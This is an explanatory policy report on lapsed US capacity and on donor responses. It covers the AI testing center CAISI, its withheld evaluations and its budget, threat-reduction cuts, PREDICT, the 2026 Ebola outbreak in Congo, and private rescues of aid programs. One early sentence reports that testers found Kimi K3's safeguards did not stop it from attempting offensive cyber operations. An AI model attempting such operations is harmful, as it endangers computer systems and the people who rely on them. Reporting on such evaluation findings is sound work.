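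The pause has been only partial. In July NIST published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which CAISI had tested with its British counterpart. The testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. On November 24 the center released draft guidance for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability that a model gives someone, for example in planning an attack. The Associated Press therefore went too far in reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research. However, the center has mostly stopped issuing regular public reports on how particular models performed.

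This also conflicts with the administration's own fiscal 2027 budget request, which includes $5 million for research and published evaluations of frontier models, the most capable ones. NIST aims to publish eight reports in 2027 if it gets the increase it requested, and four if it does not.

The national security case for some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how well a model breaks into computers, or of which safeguards fail, could help an attacker. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, accepted the general point in a June letter to two White House officials (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI, but he asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", because private researchers build on its findings and businesses need to know which Chinese models are unsafe.

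Security is a much weaker reason for withholding results on censorship, because an attacker would learn very little from them. The Action Plan had specifically asked for such results, but Khanna complained that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered how those models manipulate content.

### Closer to the White House

CAISI's tests had little influence on the administration's biggest AI decisions of 2026. The government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before it went offline, and that Fall knew what it could do. But the outcome depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Transformer's conclusion was that CAISI "isn't under threat" but "has been sidelined". (The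 publication's main funder is Coefficient Giving, itself one of the donors that might pay for AI testing.)

The White House has since become more involved in running the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying reporting by The Information, describes a plan in October to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move.

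The Associated Press described a looser arrangement on November 8, citing two former officials who said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

People disagree about whether this will weaken the center. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others expect the center to gain prominence and perhaps money. The second view deserves some weight because CAISI's main problem earlier in the year was that people in power could ignore it, and direct access to Kratsios and Cairncross might help.

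This weakens the center's credibility outside government. Companies, foreign governments and voters have reason to trust a test result if the tester gains nothing from a particular answer. Neither news report describes the White House changing a finding, but as long as most results stay unpublished, outsiders would have trouble noticing if it did.

The administration's dislike of regulation only partly explains these changes. In September Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and the administration has not said how it will check whether they comply. But the center also has a role in the government's plans to test frontier models before release. The administration seems to want test results for its own decisions and to be much less interested in an independent body that informs the public.

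### A small budget, and several proposals to raise it

For fiscal 2026, Congress provided "up to" $10 million for CAISI. That is a maximum with no minimum, whereas the statement accompanying the spending agreement, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, calls for "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research. CAISI also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps agencies upgrade their computer systems. The loan covers two years, so the center has about $15 million a year for now.

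NIST has been slow to commit its AI money. In fiscal 2025 it obligated $38.2 million of the $51 million appropriated for all its AI work. For 2026 it planned to obligate about $70 million, $14 million more than that year's appropriation.

| Measure | Amount for CAISI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million | Law |
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation plus half of the loan | About $15 million | Available that year |
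| Fiscal 2027 budget request | $27 million | Proposed by the administration |
| Fiscal 2027 House spending bill | Up to $15 million, including a grant program for chip security | Proposed by the House committee |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 | Approved by the House science committee in June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million | Discussion draft |

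The $27 million request would add $16 million to what NIST calls an existing base of $11 million. CAISI was the only part of NIST for which the administration proposed a program increase. Rapid testing of American and foreign models would receive $11 million of the increase. The increase would pay for 34 new positions, including AI research scientists at average salaries of roughly $144,000 to $169,000. Those salaries are far below what leading AI companies pay, so more money would only partly solve the center's hiring problem.

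The House Appropriations Committee (2026) offered less, up to $15 million, and told NIST to use part of it for grants on making AI chips secure and verifying their location. That could leave only slightly more for testing than the 2026 appropriation. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill lists AI among the research fields it supports at NIST, but the summary that opens the committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives no figure for the center.

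The administration asked for more CAISI funding than the House committee was willing to give, whereas in global health it proposed deep cuts that Congress resisted. Advocates for the center therefore need to persuade Congress to give it a larger budget and the White House to have it publish again.

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy organization, and 25 cosigners asked House appropriators for more money for NIST's AI work and for CAISI. The signers were a fairly broad group that included universities, AI safety groups, the software company Workday and a software industry association. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

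### The comparison with Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute does similar work and also has no direct regulatory powers. The Associated Press puts its budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times, with more than three times the staff. The ratios differ mainly because Transformer counts CAISI's loan, and both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. Even the full $27 million request would leave CAISI with about a third of that, although most leading AI developers are American.

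The British institute also seems to have more influence. It works with the country's National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulation, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser. OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found.

That last comparison may be somewhat unfair to CAISI, which could have passed on findings privately or through classified channels. Still, the publication halt leaves outsiders with little recent American work to judge, whereas they can judge the British institute's. Leung's double role also complicates the worry about independence, because closeness to the head of government has not stopped the British institute from publishing. The White House could therefore have brought CAISI's officials closer without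 keeping their reports from the public.

### Putting the center into law

The executive branch sets CAISI's duties, so Lutnick could rename it and change its mission without a vote. The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish the center in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

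The bill would authorize $20 million a year for the center, but Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, called $20 million "insufficient" for the center's many responsibilities. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it and said nobody yet knew the right amount. Transformer attributes the $20 million figure to a House rule that limits what new bills may authorize. Obernolte also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire.

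Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, told Transformer that with $20 million CAISI could do roughly its current work "maybe a little bit better". Transformer argues that setting the center's duties by statute would make it harder for a hostile administration to dismantle, and that the stability could help it recruit. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, State or Defense, because the Commerce Department's duty to promote economic growth can conflict with safety.

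Legal status would still not oblige anyone to act on the center's findings. The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte drafted with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, goes further. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private organizations to audit frontier models. Frontier companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations. The draft has stalled, largely because it would also override many state AI laws, a step most Democrats oppose.

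## What happens when capacity is allowed to lapse?

Most of the 2025 cuts are too recent for their full effects to show. Older programs that shrank or stopped have left a longer record, especially Cooperative Threat Reduction. Congress created this Pentagon program in 1991, at the urging of Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, to secure and destroy the weapons of the collapsing Soviet Union.

### Fewer dollars for threat reduction

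The biological branch of the Cooperative Threat Reduction program began by dismantling Soviet weapons facilities and later turned to helping countries around the world detect dangerous diseases. By fiscal 2016 it made up nearly 60 percent of the program's budget request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*.

The program as a whole has shrunk. The Obama administration requested $519.1 million for fiscal 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*. The fiscal 2027 request, in the Department of War's *FY2027 Security Cooperation Justification Book*, is 57 percent lower, even before adjusting for inflation.

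| Fiscal year | Administration's request | Appropriation |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $519.1 million | – |
| 2020 | – | About $374 million |
| 2021 | $239 million | $360 million |
| 2022 | $240 million | – |
| 2025 | – | $296.1 million |
| 2026 | $282.8 million | $282.8 million |
| 2027 | $221.3 million | – |

Presidents of both parties have proposed deep cuts to the program. In early 2020 the first Trump administration proposed cutting the program by 36 percent and its biological work by $76 million, or 37 percent, according to the Arms Control Association's *Budget Would Slash Nunn-Lugar Program*. Congress reversed about nine-tenths of the overall cut. A year later, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the Biden administration requested almost the same low amount as the Trump administration had. The association's *Biden Budget Cuts Threat Reduction Efforts* quotes Representative Ruben Gallego, who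 chaired the House subcommittee that oversees the program, saying "we need to double down".

The program's funding has nonetheless fallen by about a quarter since 2020, mostly after Congress rejected a sudden cut of more than a third. The fiscal 2025 appropriation, which appears in the Department of Defense's *FY2026 Security Cooperation Justification Book*, was a fifth below the 2020 level, and it fell again in 2026. The 2027 request would cut another 22 percent.

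It is hard to tell what work these reductions ended, because the budget books list no canceled projects and give no separate figure for the biological branch. They explain only that the Pentagon wants allies to share more of the burden. The clearest case of work that stopped is in Russia, and funding cuts did not cause it. The program ran biological projects there from 1996 until the invasion of Crimea in 2014, according to a fact sheet from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (2022). Russia had inherited laboratories from the largest biological weapons program in history. The National Academies' *A Strategic Vision for Biological Threat Reduction* (2020) argues that contact between scientists on shared health problems opens channels of communication and improves American security. More money could not have kept those channels open in Russia, because the obstacle was political.

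### PREDICT before COVID-19

USAID launched PREDICT in 2009 to look for animal viruses that might spread to people. It identified about 1,200 viruses, including more than 160 new coronaviruses, and supported 60 foreign laboratories, according to a Los Angeles Times story carried by TribLive. It also trained nearly 7,000 people in 30 countries.

PREDICT's second five-year term ended on schedule on September 30, 2019, and USAID officials wanted to continue this type of work, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA, 2020). But they had no successor program ready. USAID gave the project six more months, without new money, to write its final reports, the Los Angeles Times (2020) reported. Field work stopped, and the partner organizations laid off dozens of scientists and analysts, according to Peter Daszak, who led one of those organizations.

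The virus that causes COVID-19 probably began spreading less than two months later. On April 1, 2020, USAID revived PREDICT with $2.26 million for six months. According to the PREDICT Consortium, this money helped partner laboratories detect the new virus and search stored specimens for its relatives. USAID also planned to start a $100 million successor, Stop Spillover, in October 2020, according to International Business Times' *US Virus-Hunting Project Back On Track After Untimely Expiration In 2019*. The regular field program therefore had a gap of about a year, even though USAID was willing to restart the work.

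Continuing PREDICT without a break would almost certainly not have prevented the pandemic. Its teams had sampled more than 160,000 animals and people without finding the virus that caused it. Wikipedia's *Predict (USAID)* summarizes a common criticism, that watching for unusual illness in people does more to prevent pandemics than cataloguing animal viruses, because predicting which of those viruses will spread is so hard. The Wuhan Institute of Virology, which had received equipment money from USAID, still had its laboratory capacity after PREDICT's field work ended, and it identified the new virus quickly.

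The more plausible loss was in other countries. PREDICT's partner laboratories in Africa and Asia received no new project money between October 2019 and March 2020, shortly before and during the virus's arrival there. With that money, some might have started testing sooner, though nobody knows by how much. A foundation could probably have provided similar bridge funding in October for a few million dollars, though at the time it would have looked like paying for a finished project.

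### The US response to Ebola in 2026

In May 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo confirmed an Ebola outbreak centered in the eastern province of Ituri. By December 2 it had caused 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), making it the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record. It was the first major test of American outbreak response since USAID closed.

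KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026) found that the government responded about as fast as it had in the two earlier large outbreaks and provided more money early on, although many critics had expected a slow response. The table uses KFF's figures, except for the 2026 cases and deaths, which are WHO's.

| | West Africa, 2014–2016 | Congo, 2018–2020 | Congo, 2026 |
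|---|---|---|---|
| Early US funding | $21 million by August 2014 | $98 million in 11 months | $375 million pledged by June 19 |
| CDC opened its emergency operations center | 110 days after first confirmed cases | 10 months after | 2 days after |
| CDC field staff in the main affected countries | 5 in Guinea in March 2014 | 17 by May 2019 | 23 in July 2026 |
| Lead US agency | USAID | USAID | State Department |
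| Vaccine | Trials from 2015 | More than 236,000 people vaccinated | Trials from July 2026 |
| Cases and deaths | 28,610 and 11,323 | 3,470 and 2,287 | 12,550 and 6,209 by December 2 |

The United States pledged 41 percent of the total from all donors, the same share it had paid in West Africa. It also gave $50 million to CEPI for a vaccine against this species of the virus. Pledged money is not always paid, but the State Department had already committed $270 million by June 12.

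The government was less well organized than before. Two State Department bureaus with reduced staffs took over from USAID's disaster office. The National Security Council had no official responsible for outbreak response until July. It also lacked one in 2018, after the first Trump administration disbanded its global health security team. The United States no longer coordinates formally with WHO, although the joint response plan still lists CDC as a co-leader for surveillance and laboratories.

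A CDC expert told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that the agency was "incredibly short-staffed" because it had not replaced many of the experts who left. The New York Times' *Efforts to Contain Ebola May Have Been Hindered* reported that the administration had indefinitely paused research at one of the few institutes in the world that can safely study Ebola. Neither report shows how much these losses slowed the response.

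In one case the government had the capacity but chose not to use it. Patrick LaRochelle, an American doctor, was exposed to Ebola in May. Polity's *How Trump's America First policy hit the Ebola response in Congo* (2026) reports that the government had rushed him home after an exposure in 2018, and that this time at least three of the 13 US biocontainment centers had agreed to treat him and an infected colleague. But officials did not want to bring infected Americans home, and KFF reports that two health workers went to Germany instead. Donor funding for more beds would not have changed that decision.

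The outbreak has continued despite rapid funding. In early December the virus was still spreading in 44 of the 69 affected health zones, and health workers were following up 79 to 84 percent of patients' contacts, against a target of 95 percent. WHO blames insecurity, lack of transport and community fear, among other things. The outbreak is more than three times the size of the one in 2018–2020, but the lack of a vaccine may explain much of the difference.

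### Why the outbreak went unnoticed

The first known patient in the Ebola outbreak, a health worker, fell ill around April 24. WHO heard of unexplained deaths on May 5, and the national laboratory in Kinshasa identified the virus on May 14. When officials announced the outbreak the next day, there were already 246 suspected cases and 65 deaths. No earlier Ebola outbreak was so large when it was announced, according to Think Global Health (2026), which compared it with five others since 2000.

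Mirugwe compares the delay with outbreaks in WHO's African region between 2017 and 2019. The median time to detection was 8 days, and the middle half of outbreaks took between 2 and 28 days. He puts the 2026 delay well outside that range, but this depends on the starting date. Identifying the virus took 20 days counting from the first known patient, which is slow but within the range. It took about six weeks counting from around April 1, when CDC has estimated the outbreak began.

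USAID used to help with several of the steps that failed. Michigan Public's *U.S. aid cuts may have delayed detecting this Ebola outbreak* (2026) reports that sample shipments to Kinshasa ran late and that poor handling degraded some samples. Ana Bodipo-Mbuyamba, who ran USAID's health office in Congo until 2023, recalled using aid money to hire a plane for samples from remote areas. Funding for humanitarian groups, which often notice outbreaks first in war zones, fell from more than $900 million in 2024 to $179 million in the first year of the new administration. One of these groups, the International Rescue Committee (2026), had cut its work from five areas of Ituri to two. Doctors in Congo said they were paying for phone credit, fuel and transport themselves to keep basic surveillance going (Infection Control Today, 2026).

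But the first failure was in the test. This outbreak involves the Bundibugyo species of Ebola virus, and the standard rapid test detects only the more common Zaire species. *Known pathogen, unprepared system* (Akande, Bright and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 samples tested negative at the provincial laboratory in Bunia, which may have led doctors to suspect malaria or something similar. A fully funded surveillance network using the same test would have got the same false negatives. The lack of a suitable rapid test long predates 2025; nobody had developed one because Bundibugyo outbreaks had been rare and small.

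Atul Gawande, who led USAID's global health work under President Biden, wrote in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that an Ebola outbreak in 2022 was detected in less than 48 hours and killed one person. The comparison with 2022 is somewhat unfair because that outbreak was caused by the Zaire species of the virus. American health aid to Congo also had not collapsed. According to KFF, the United States paid out $165.8 million there in fiscal 2025, more than the $146.4 million in 2018, although most of it went to malaria, HIV and other routine programs.

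The State Department says that the reorganization has not harmed its ability to respond to Ebola and has made its work "more aligned and effective". KFF's comparison partly supports this, but the department's statement does not address the stronger criticism, which is about detection.

Mirugwe calls the evidence linking the aid cuts to late detection circumstantial, because nobody has published a list of which surveillance activities in eastern Congo stopped. Most likely, the wrong test caused the first delay and the loss of transport and field staff made it longer. After a negative result in Bunia, the next step was to send samples quickly to Kinshasa, work that USAID had supported. More money would probably have shortened the delay by days, perhaps a few weeks.

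Uganda offers a partial comparison. The same virus crossed the border in May, but Uganda had only 20 confirmed cases, and WHO declared the outbreak there over on August 25. More than 100 CDC staff were in the country, but Uganda also had the great advantage of knowing which virus to test for. Its earlier experience was worse. DW relays a New York Times report that US embassy staff in Kampala thought the 2025 cuts had aggravated a previous Ebola outbreak. Elon Musk, then leading the government's cost-cutting effort, admitted to canceling some Ebola work "accidentally" and "very briefly", but the Times found that not all of the work resumed.

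### Deaths in models and deaths on record

The best-known figures for deaths from the aid cuts run into the millions. They come from models, which work in two main ways.

The first kind simulates a disease. *Effects of reductions in US foreign assistance on HIV, tuberculosis, family planning* used six models of HIV alone. Its researchers ran each scenario twice, once with constant funding and once with all American money gone and no replacement. The estimate is the difference:

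extra deaths = deaths without US funding − deaths with constant funding

For 2025 to 2030 this came to 4.1 million additional AIDS deaths in 55 countries. The range was 1.6 million to 6.6 million.

The second kind starts from past statistics. *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* estimated how death rates had varied with USAID funding. Higher funding was associated with 15 percent lower mortality overall and 32 percent lower mortality in children under five, according to a summary in *USA's exit from the WHO and freeze on USAID funds globally*. The study then projected about 14 million additional deaths by 2030 without the funding, including 4.5 million young children. This method covers more causes of death than a disease model, but it relies more heavily on the assumption that USAID's money caused the lower death rates. Countries that received more aid may also have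 improved for other reasons.

A third estimate, from an online "impact counter," put the toll at 62,557 adults and 130,535 children by mid-April 2025. The estimate rises as time passes and is not based on individually recorded deaths, though people often quote it as a count.

The headline forecasts are based on a harsher cut than the one that followed. Congress kept most global health funding, and HIV programs fared better than most. The 4.1 million figure is therefore best read as an estimate for a complete withdrawal, which did not happen. The real toll could still be large, since agencies have been slow to spend what Congress gave them. The disease models cover only HIV, tuberculosis, family planning and maternal and child health, so they don't measure the harm from missing an outbreak.

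Direct observations are much more limited. *Consequences of United States funding suspensions on community‐led HIV services* surveyed groups in Latin America and the Caribbean in early 2025. Sixty percent had received US money in the past year, and 87 percent of those had lost it, at least temporarily. The researchers estimated that 156,164 people might lose access to services, but they did not observe what happened to the patients. Deaths from interrupted HIV treatment can take years to appear, and the surveillance systems that would record them have also lost support. Ebola deaths are on record, but nobody has worked out how many of them earlier detection would have prevented.

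### What goes first, and what money can buy back

Funding for small running costs disappears first, sometimes within days. Without fuel and phone credit, a trained health worker can't visit a suspected case or report it. Fuel and phone credit are also the cheapest things to restore, provided the worker is still there.

Programs then lose their staff. PREDICT's partners laid off staff as soon as its funding ended, and half of the African countries in the assessment cited earlier could keep laboratories running for no more than three months without outside support. There is little good evidence on how long rehiring takes or what it costs. The time must vary a lot by job. A new driver can start within weeks, but replacing an epidemiologist who knows the local clinics and languages may take years.

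A cold chain is the refrigerated storage and transport that keeps samples and vaccines usable. It can fail on a single trip, and buying another refrigerator won't help if nobody knows how to pack the samples. Storage can be more durable than transport. PREDICT's partners could still use their frozen specimens in 2020, six months after field work stopped.

Data missed during a lapse often can't be recovered. Researchers later worked out that the Ebola virus had spread unnoticed for several weeks before May, but by then health workers could no longer trace the early patients' contacts. A laboratory that kept samples can test them later and fill in part of the record, but a later grant can't replace samples that nobody took.

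Trust takes longest to rebuild, and funders cannot control how long it takes. Bodipo-Mbuyamba said it took years to win over communities that were wary of outsiders. The U.S. CDC learned of the Ebola outbreak only a day before Congo declared it, later than usual, and some experts suspect that the American withdrawal from WHO was one reason. Salim Abdool Karim is a South African epidemiologist on the emergency committee of Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency. He told NPR "We've moved on" and said that he and his colleagues were not waiting for the United States.

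Testing was much easier to restore. Akande and colleagues report that Congo went from one laboratory that could detect Bundibugyo to 19, which together processed more than 3,000 tests a day. WHO approved the first test for emergency use on July 2, seven weeks after the Kinshasa laboratory identified the virus. By then the outbreak was already among the largest in history.

The emergency was also expensive. In June the White House asked Congress for $1.4 billion for Ebola, slightly more than the $1.25 billion the United States had provided for outbreak work in more than 50 countries in fiscal 2024. If better surveillance in eastern Congo cost $10 million a year, it would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of a $1.4 billion emergency by about 0.7 percentage points (10 ÷ 1,400), even without counting the lives saved. Most of the savings would go to governments, so a donor would have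 to care about the public benefit. The result also depends on how much surveillance lowers the risk, which researchers have rarely measured.

### When a lapse does little harm

That lack of measurement also supports the other side. Mirugwe cites government evaluations which found that published research seldom checked whether spending on surveillance led to earlier detection. Some programs may have achieved very little, in which case closing them would do little harm. Donors have no better evidence that every canceled program was working than officials have that it was waste.

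Some programs also survive without their original funder. Mirugwe mentions a review of donor-funded health programs in Africa in which fewer than four in five continued after the first funding period. If the share was close to four in five, most programs did continue, though Mirugwe treats the figure as a sign of fragility. Unlike the programs frozen in 2025, however, they usually had a known end date and could prepare for it. African institutions have also taken on more of the coordination. In May 2026 Africa CDC declared a continental emergency and drew up a joint Ebola plan with WHO.

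PREDICT is probably the best example of a lapse with little measurable harm. It is hard to name a security failure that followed the loss of threat reduction funding, but this is weak evidence that the loss was harmless, because the program exists to prevent rare disasters. If a cut doubled the yearly chance of a theft from a pathogen collection from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the chance of getting through ten years without a theft would fall only from 99 percent to 98 percent, so a quiet decade would be almost equally likely with or without the cut.

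Ordinary outbreaks are common enough to allow a fairer test. Researchers could compare how long African health authorities took to detect them in each district before and after 2025, and check whether detection slowed in the districts that lost American support. As of September 2026, Mirugwe knew of no such comparison for the parts of Congo where Ebola spread.

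## How much of the gap have donors filled, and how much could they?

Private donors have replaced very little of the foreign aid that stopped in 2025. Emergency appeals that opened that February raised more than $125 million in eight months (Beaty, 2025, *Private donors raise more than $125M to fund aid programs*). That is about 0.5% of the $27.7 billion in uncommitted money left in the awards that USAID planned to end. Known foundation gifts outside the appeals are in the tens of millions of dollars. Almost none of this money went to biosecurity.

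### The emergency funds

Most of the $125 million went through Project Resource Optimization (PRO). Rosenbaum, who leads PRO, recalled in *How to Triage Billions in Aid Cuts* that it began with two foundations that wanted to provide bridge funding for the most important canceled projects. Rosenbaum and the rest of the small staff used to work at USAID. According to the Center for Global Development, which hosts PRO, they tracked which awards the government had ended, talked to the organizations that ran them, and ranked the projects by how many lives each dollar could save if it came quickly. Donors then picked projects from the list.

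By September 2025, all of the roughly 80 projects on PRO's first list had funding for another 12 months. The Center for Global Development's *PRO Initiative Reaches Funding Milestone for about 80 Projects and $110M raised* (2025) puts the total at more than $110 million, for work in over 30 countries. PRO expected the projects to reach about 41 million people, which works out at less than $3 each. More than 35 million of them are counted under "basic health services", so for most people, being reached probably means that a local clinic or health worker kept operating. The numbers of people reached are forecasts, and nobody has yet published a count of what the projects achieved.

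PRO kept costs down by asking organizations to cut their programs to the essentials. Helen Keller Intl, a nutrition charity, had been running one program in Nigeria for $7 million a year and offered donors a version for $1.5 million. If every project's budget had shrunk by the same proportion, $110 million would have preserved the core of programs that used to cost about $510 million a year (110 × 7 ÷ 1.5). Helen Keller may not be typical, though, and the smaller program presumably treats fewer children. Another grantee, Village Enterprise, received $1.3 million through PRO for its antipoverty work in Rwanda. It also raised $2 million from its own donors and drew on an unrestricted $7 million gift that MacKenzie Scott had made in 2023, so its reserves seem to have mattered at least as much as the PRO grant.

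Founders Pledge and The Life You Can Save, a charity that recommends antipoverty groups, ran a smaller fund that raised $13.1 million in six months, according to The Life You Can Save's *Rapid Response Fund*. At first the fund considered only organizations that the two charities had already vetted. It judged grants by what an extra dollar would achieve that would not have happened otherwise, according to The Life You Can Save's *Over 100 Days of Rapid Response with Founders Pledge*. After about two months, it began splitting the cost of larger grants 70/30 with PRO.

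The two charities estimate that the Rapid Response Fund saved more than 4,000 lives. That would be about $3,300 per life, which is very good value, but the estimate is also a projection. Helen Keller's work in Nigeria accounts for about 1,600 of those lives, and the fund's $1.5 million grant for it appears to be the same one that PRO arranged. Adding together the totals for the various rescues would therefore count some money twice.

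Donations slowed after the initial shock. Katrina Sill of Founders Pledge told Devex that this made sense because donors had only a short time before programs shut down. The Rapid Response Fund closed, and both charities moved the work into their regular long-term funds. PRO continued on a smaller scale. By January 2026, it and the donation platform GlobalGiving had raised more than $7 million for African programs, according to GlobalGiving (2026).

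USAID's innovation division, DIV, which had paid for trials of new antipoverty ideas, survived by leaving government. In 2026 it was operating as a private nonprofit, the DIV Fund. Fortune (2026) reports that it has set aside $20 million for groups it had supported before and $28 million for new grants. Its two main funders are Coefficient Giving and an anonymous donor. Coefficient had given the division $45 million while it was part of USAID, so the new nonprofit started with a donor who knew its work.

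### GiveWell and the malaria campaigns

GiveWell, which researches the most cost-effective ways to save and improve lives, was more selective. It approved 131 grants worth $418 million in 2025. According to GiveWell, 25 of them, worth about $53 million (13 percent of the total), responded directly to the American cuts. Many of the programs it knew best lost funding that year. Most of the $53 million went to preventing and treating malaria.

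The clearest successful use of bridge funding is among the malaria grants. Seasonal malaria chemoprevention gives young children preventive drugs each month during the rainy season, so a campaign that starts late misses part of the season. When American payments became uncertain, GiveWell paid for some of the preparation in six countries. The US government reinstated its funding in time for five of them, so GiveWell had to help pay for the campaign itself in only one (GiveWell 2025). GiveWell thinks some of the campaigns might not have happened without this backstop. Although GiveWell is judging its own grants, the claim is plausible because the preparation had to be done before a fixed deadline.

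GiveWell also found that paying for only one part of a program may achieve nothing. A country may have malaria drugs but no trucks to deliver them or trained people to hand them out. USAID often paid for several of these things at once, and a donor who replaces only the cheapest may buy drugs that stay in a warehouse. PRO addressed this problem with stripped-down budgets that kept programs smaller but complete.

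### The rescue of the health surveys

The largest known rescue of health data is that of the Demographic and Health Surveys, which have tracked measures such as child deaths and HIV prevalence in poorer countries for 40 years. In early 2025 the administration ended a $236.8 million contract to fund the program from 2024 to 2029, halting more than two dozen surveys, according to Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*. The Gates Foundation then gave $39 million over three years, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. The Gates money is $13 million a year, compared with an average of about $47 million under the old contract.

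The smaller sum paid for a good deal of work. PRB, a nonprofit that studies population data, reports in *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) that by May 2026, 15 surveys were under way and the program had released six new datasets in six months. The old data also remain free to use. But The DHS Program says it is continuing only selected services, and the rescue funding has not yet covered surveys of clinics or updates to the questionnaires. Some countries are still looking for funders for their surveys.

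The Gates grant ends in 2028, and no funder is confirmed after that. Jacob Adetunji of the foundation said the effort had had limited success in attracting other donors. "I don't really know what the result will be," he said. A United Nations task force plans to propose a long-term arrangement in March 2027.

The surveys are valuable for judging the aid cuts because they supply 57 percent of the UN's data on deaths of young children in the least developed countries. Without them, estimates of how many children died after 2025 would depend even more on models. Surveyors visit households only every few years, so the surveys could not have detected the Ebola outbreak in Congo.

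### Why so little went to biosecurity

The Rapid Response Fund made 13 grants, one of them to an undisclosed recipient. None of the 12 it describes pays for outbreak detection, and the closest is $2 million for routine childhood vaccines in Mozambique. PRO's announcement of its 80 projects highlights malnutrition, safe water, care in pregnancy and HIV medicine. The $2 million that the WHO Foundation raised for the measles laboratories is one of the few rescues that clearly support outbreak surveillance, and it is less than 2 percent of what PRO raised.

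The selection methods probably explain much of this. PRO and the Rapid Response Fund looked for programs that would, with reasonable confidence, soon save many lives per dollar. Those criteria favor a feeding program, whose staff can estimate how many malnourished children they will treat this year, over a laboratory that watches for rare outbreaks and can't predict when it will next find one.

Suppose a laboratory costs $1 million a year and prevents 5,000 deaths whenever it catches a major outbreak early. If it has a 2 percent chance of catching one each year, it saves an average of 100 lives a year at $10,000 each, three times the Rapid Response Fund's estimated cost per life. If the chance is 10 percent, it saves 500 lives a year at $2,000 each, which is cheaper than the fund's grants. Nobody has measured that chance well enough to know which figure is closer, so a careful charity that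 ranks projects by their evidence would tend to choose the feeding program. That choice is defensible for any one grant, but when every emergency fund uses a similar rule, surveillance gets almost nothing.

Donors who specialize in catastrophic risks have given more to biosecurity. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and passed $150 million partway through 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). But Coefficient presents this growth as a response to urgent risks, including those from advanced AI. The growth is mostly an expansion of its existing work, and only a small part is likely to be backfilling.

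### What CEPI's money bought from Moderna

The best-known rescue in biosecurity itself is of Moderna's mRNA vaccine against pandemic flu. HHS had awarded the company $766 million and canceled the awards in May 2025. That December, CEPI agreed to provide up to $54.3 million, about 7 percent of that amount, as Fierce Biotech's *After HHS funding was scrapped, CEPI fronts up to $54M* (2025) reports. CEPI's share of the money Moderna actually lost is probably somewhat higher, because the company must have used part of the awards before the cancellation.

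CEPI's money pays for one step, a phase 3 trial in the United States and Britain that Moderna planned to start in early 2026. Phase 3 is the large trial regulators normally require before licensing a vaccine. The sum can be fairly small because the early trials were finished and Moderna will also use results from its seasonal flu vaccine to support its license application. If the trial succeeds, the world could have a licensed mRNA vaccine against H5 flu, the family that includes H5N1.

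The federal awards were meant to support a wider group of pandemic flu vaccines than CEPI's grant does. They also gave the US government the right to buy doses before a pandemic, which CEPI's grant does not replace. In return for the grant, Moderna promised to reserve 20 percent of its capacity to make H5 pandemic vaccine for low- and middle-income countries, at affordable prices. Moderna's British plant would also be expected to help supply an approved vaccine in an H5N1 pandemic, according to pharmaphorum's *CEPI steps in to fund Moderna's pandemic flu jab*. A donor concerned with the whole world might even consider this shift in early access from the United States to poorer countries an improvement, provided somebody pays to make the vaccine.

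It is also hard to call this private backfilling, because CEPI is a public-private partnership that gets much of its money from governments. Congress wants the United States to start contributing again, so American taxpayers could help fund the organization that took over a project their own health department had rejected.

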